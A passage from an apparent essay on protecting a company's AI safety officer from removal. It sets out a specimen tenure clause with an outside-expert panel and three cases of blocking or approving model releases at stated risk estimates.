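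The panel should see only what the officer knew when she decided. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when they heard that the patient had died. Experts who know that a model caused an accident may make the same mistake about the officer who approved it.

### A specimen clause

None of these solutions works well alone. A company could combine them in a clause like this:

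1. The company may remove the safety officer before her term ends only for serious misconduct, neglect of duty, inability to do the job, or persistently poor judgment.
2. No single decision to approve, delay or block a release is a ground for removal if it was within her remit, she had considered the evidence that company policy requires, she had disclosed any personal interest, and she honestly believed the reasons she wrote down at the time. It does not matter how the decision turned out.
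3. Persistently poor judgment means a pattern of decisions that no competent expert could defend on the evidence available at the time. Her forecasting record may help to prove it, but only after 400 forecasts on questions that outsiders chose.
4. The company must give her the charge and the evidence in writing, and 14 days to reply. Three outside experts then have 30 days to decide whether a ground exists, and all three must agree. If they find one, the independent directors may remove her.
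5. Her holds on releases stay in force until the experts decide.

The company and the officer should agree on a list of perhaps a dozen experts when she takes the job, and draw three of them by lot if a dispute arises. If each side picked a member instead, the member she picked would have a veto, because the panel must be unanimous.

A company could adopt this clause by contract, and a state might use a similar one for its own officials. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't apply it to members of a federal AI commission.

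### Three cases

In the first case, the officer puts the risk from a new model at 10%. The board's limit is 5%, so she blocks the release. Three months later, outside testers conclude that the model was harmless. The company has lost a lot of money, but it can't remove her under paragraph 2. The result is also very weak evidence about her judgment, because if she blocked ten models and was right that each carried a 10% risk, about nine of them would still have been harmless.

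She has less protection if she repeatedly blocks models for reasons that nobody else finds convincing. The company could then use paragraph 3, and the experts would look at her written reasons instead of counting how many of the blocked models were harmless.

In the second case, the officer puts the risk at 2% and approves the release, and the model causes serious harm. Paragraph 2 protects her here too, because even perfect estimates of 2% will be followed by harm one time in 50. People who were hurt may find this very hard to accept, and the company will be under pressure to dismiss someone. A second accident in ten such approvals would give the company good reason to ask the experts about a pattern, because the chance of two or more would be only about 1.6% if her estimates were right.

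A company that fears accidents much more than delays could protect only decisions to block. In the earlier example, an officer who was certain to lose her job after an accident, but not after a delay, blocked models once the risk reached 3.3% instead of 5%. That is a fairly small move toward caution, and some companies might welcome it. But they would sometimes dismiss a good officer for bad luck.

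In the third case, the officer approves a model without opening the test report. This is neglect of duty even if the model turns out to be harmless, and it would also have been neglect if she had blocked the model without opening the report. Experts who disagree about the risk can still reach that conclusion from the access records.

The case would be harder if the safety officer had read her staff's ten-page summary of the 900-page report instead of the report itself. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and suitable experts, and a safety officer needs similar freedom. Company policy should therefore say in advance which documents she must read herself.

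The case would be harder still if she had read everything except one appendix, and the company raised this two days after she blocked a release. The experts would need to ask whether the appendix could have changed her decision, and whether the company had ever complained when she skipped appendices before approving a model.
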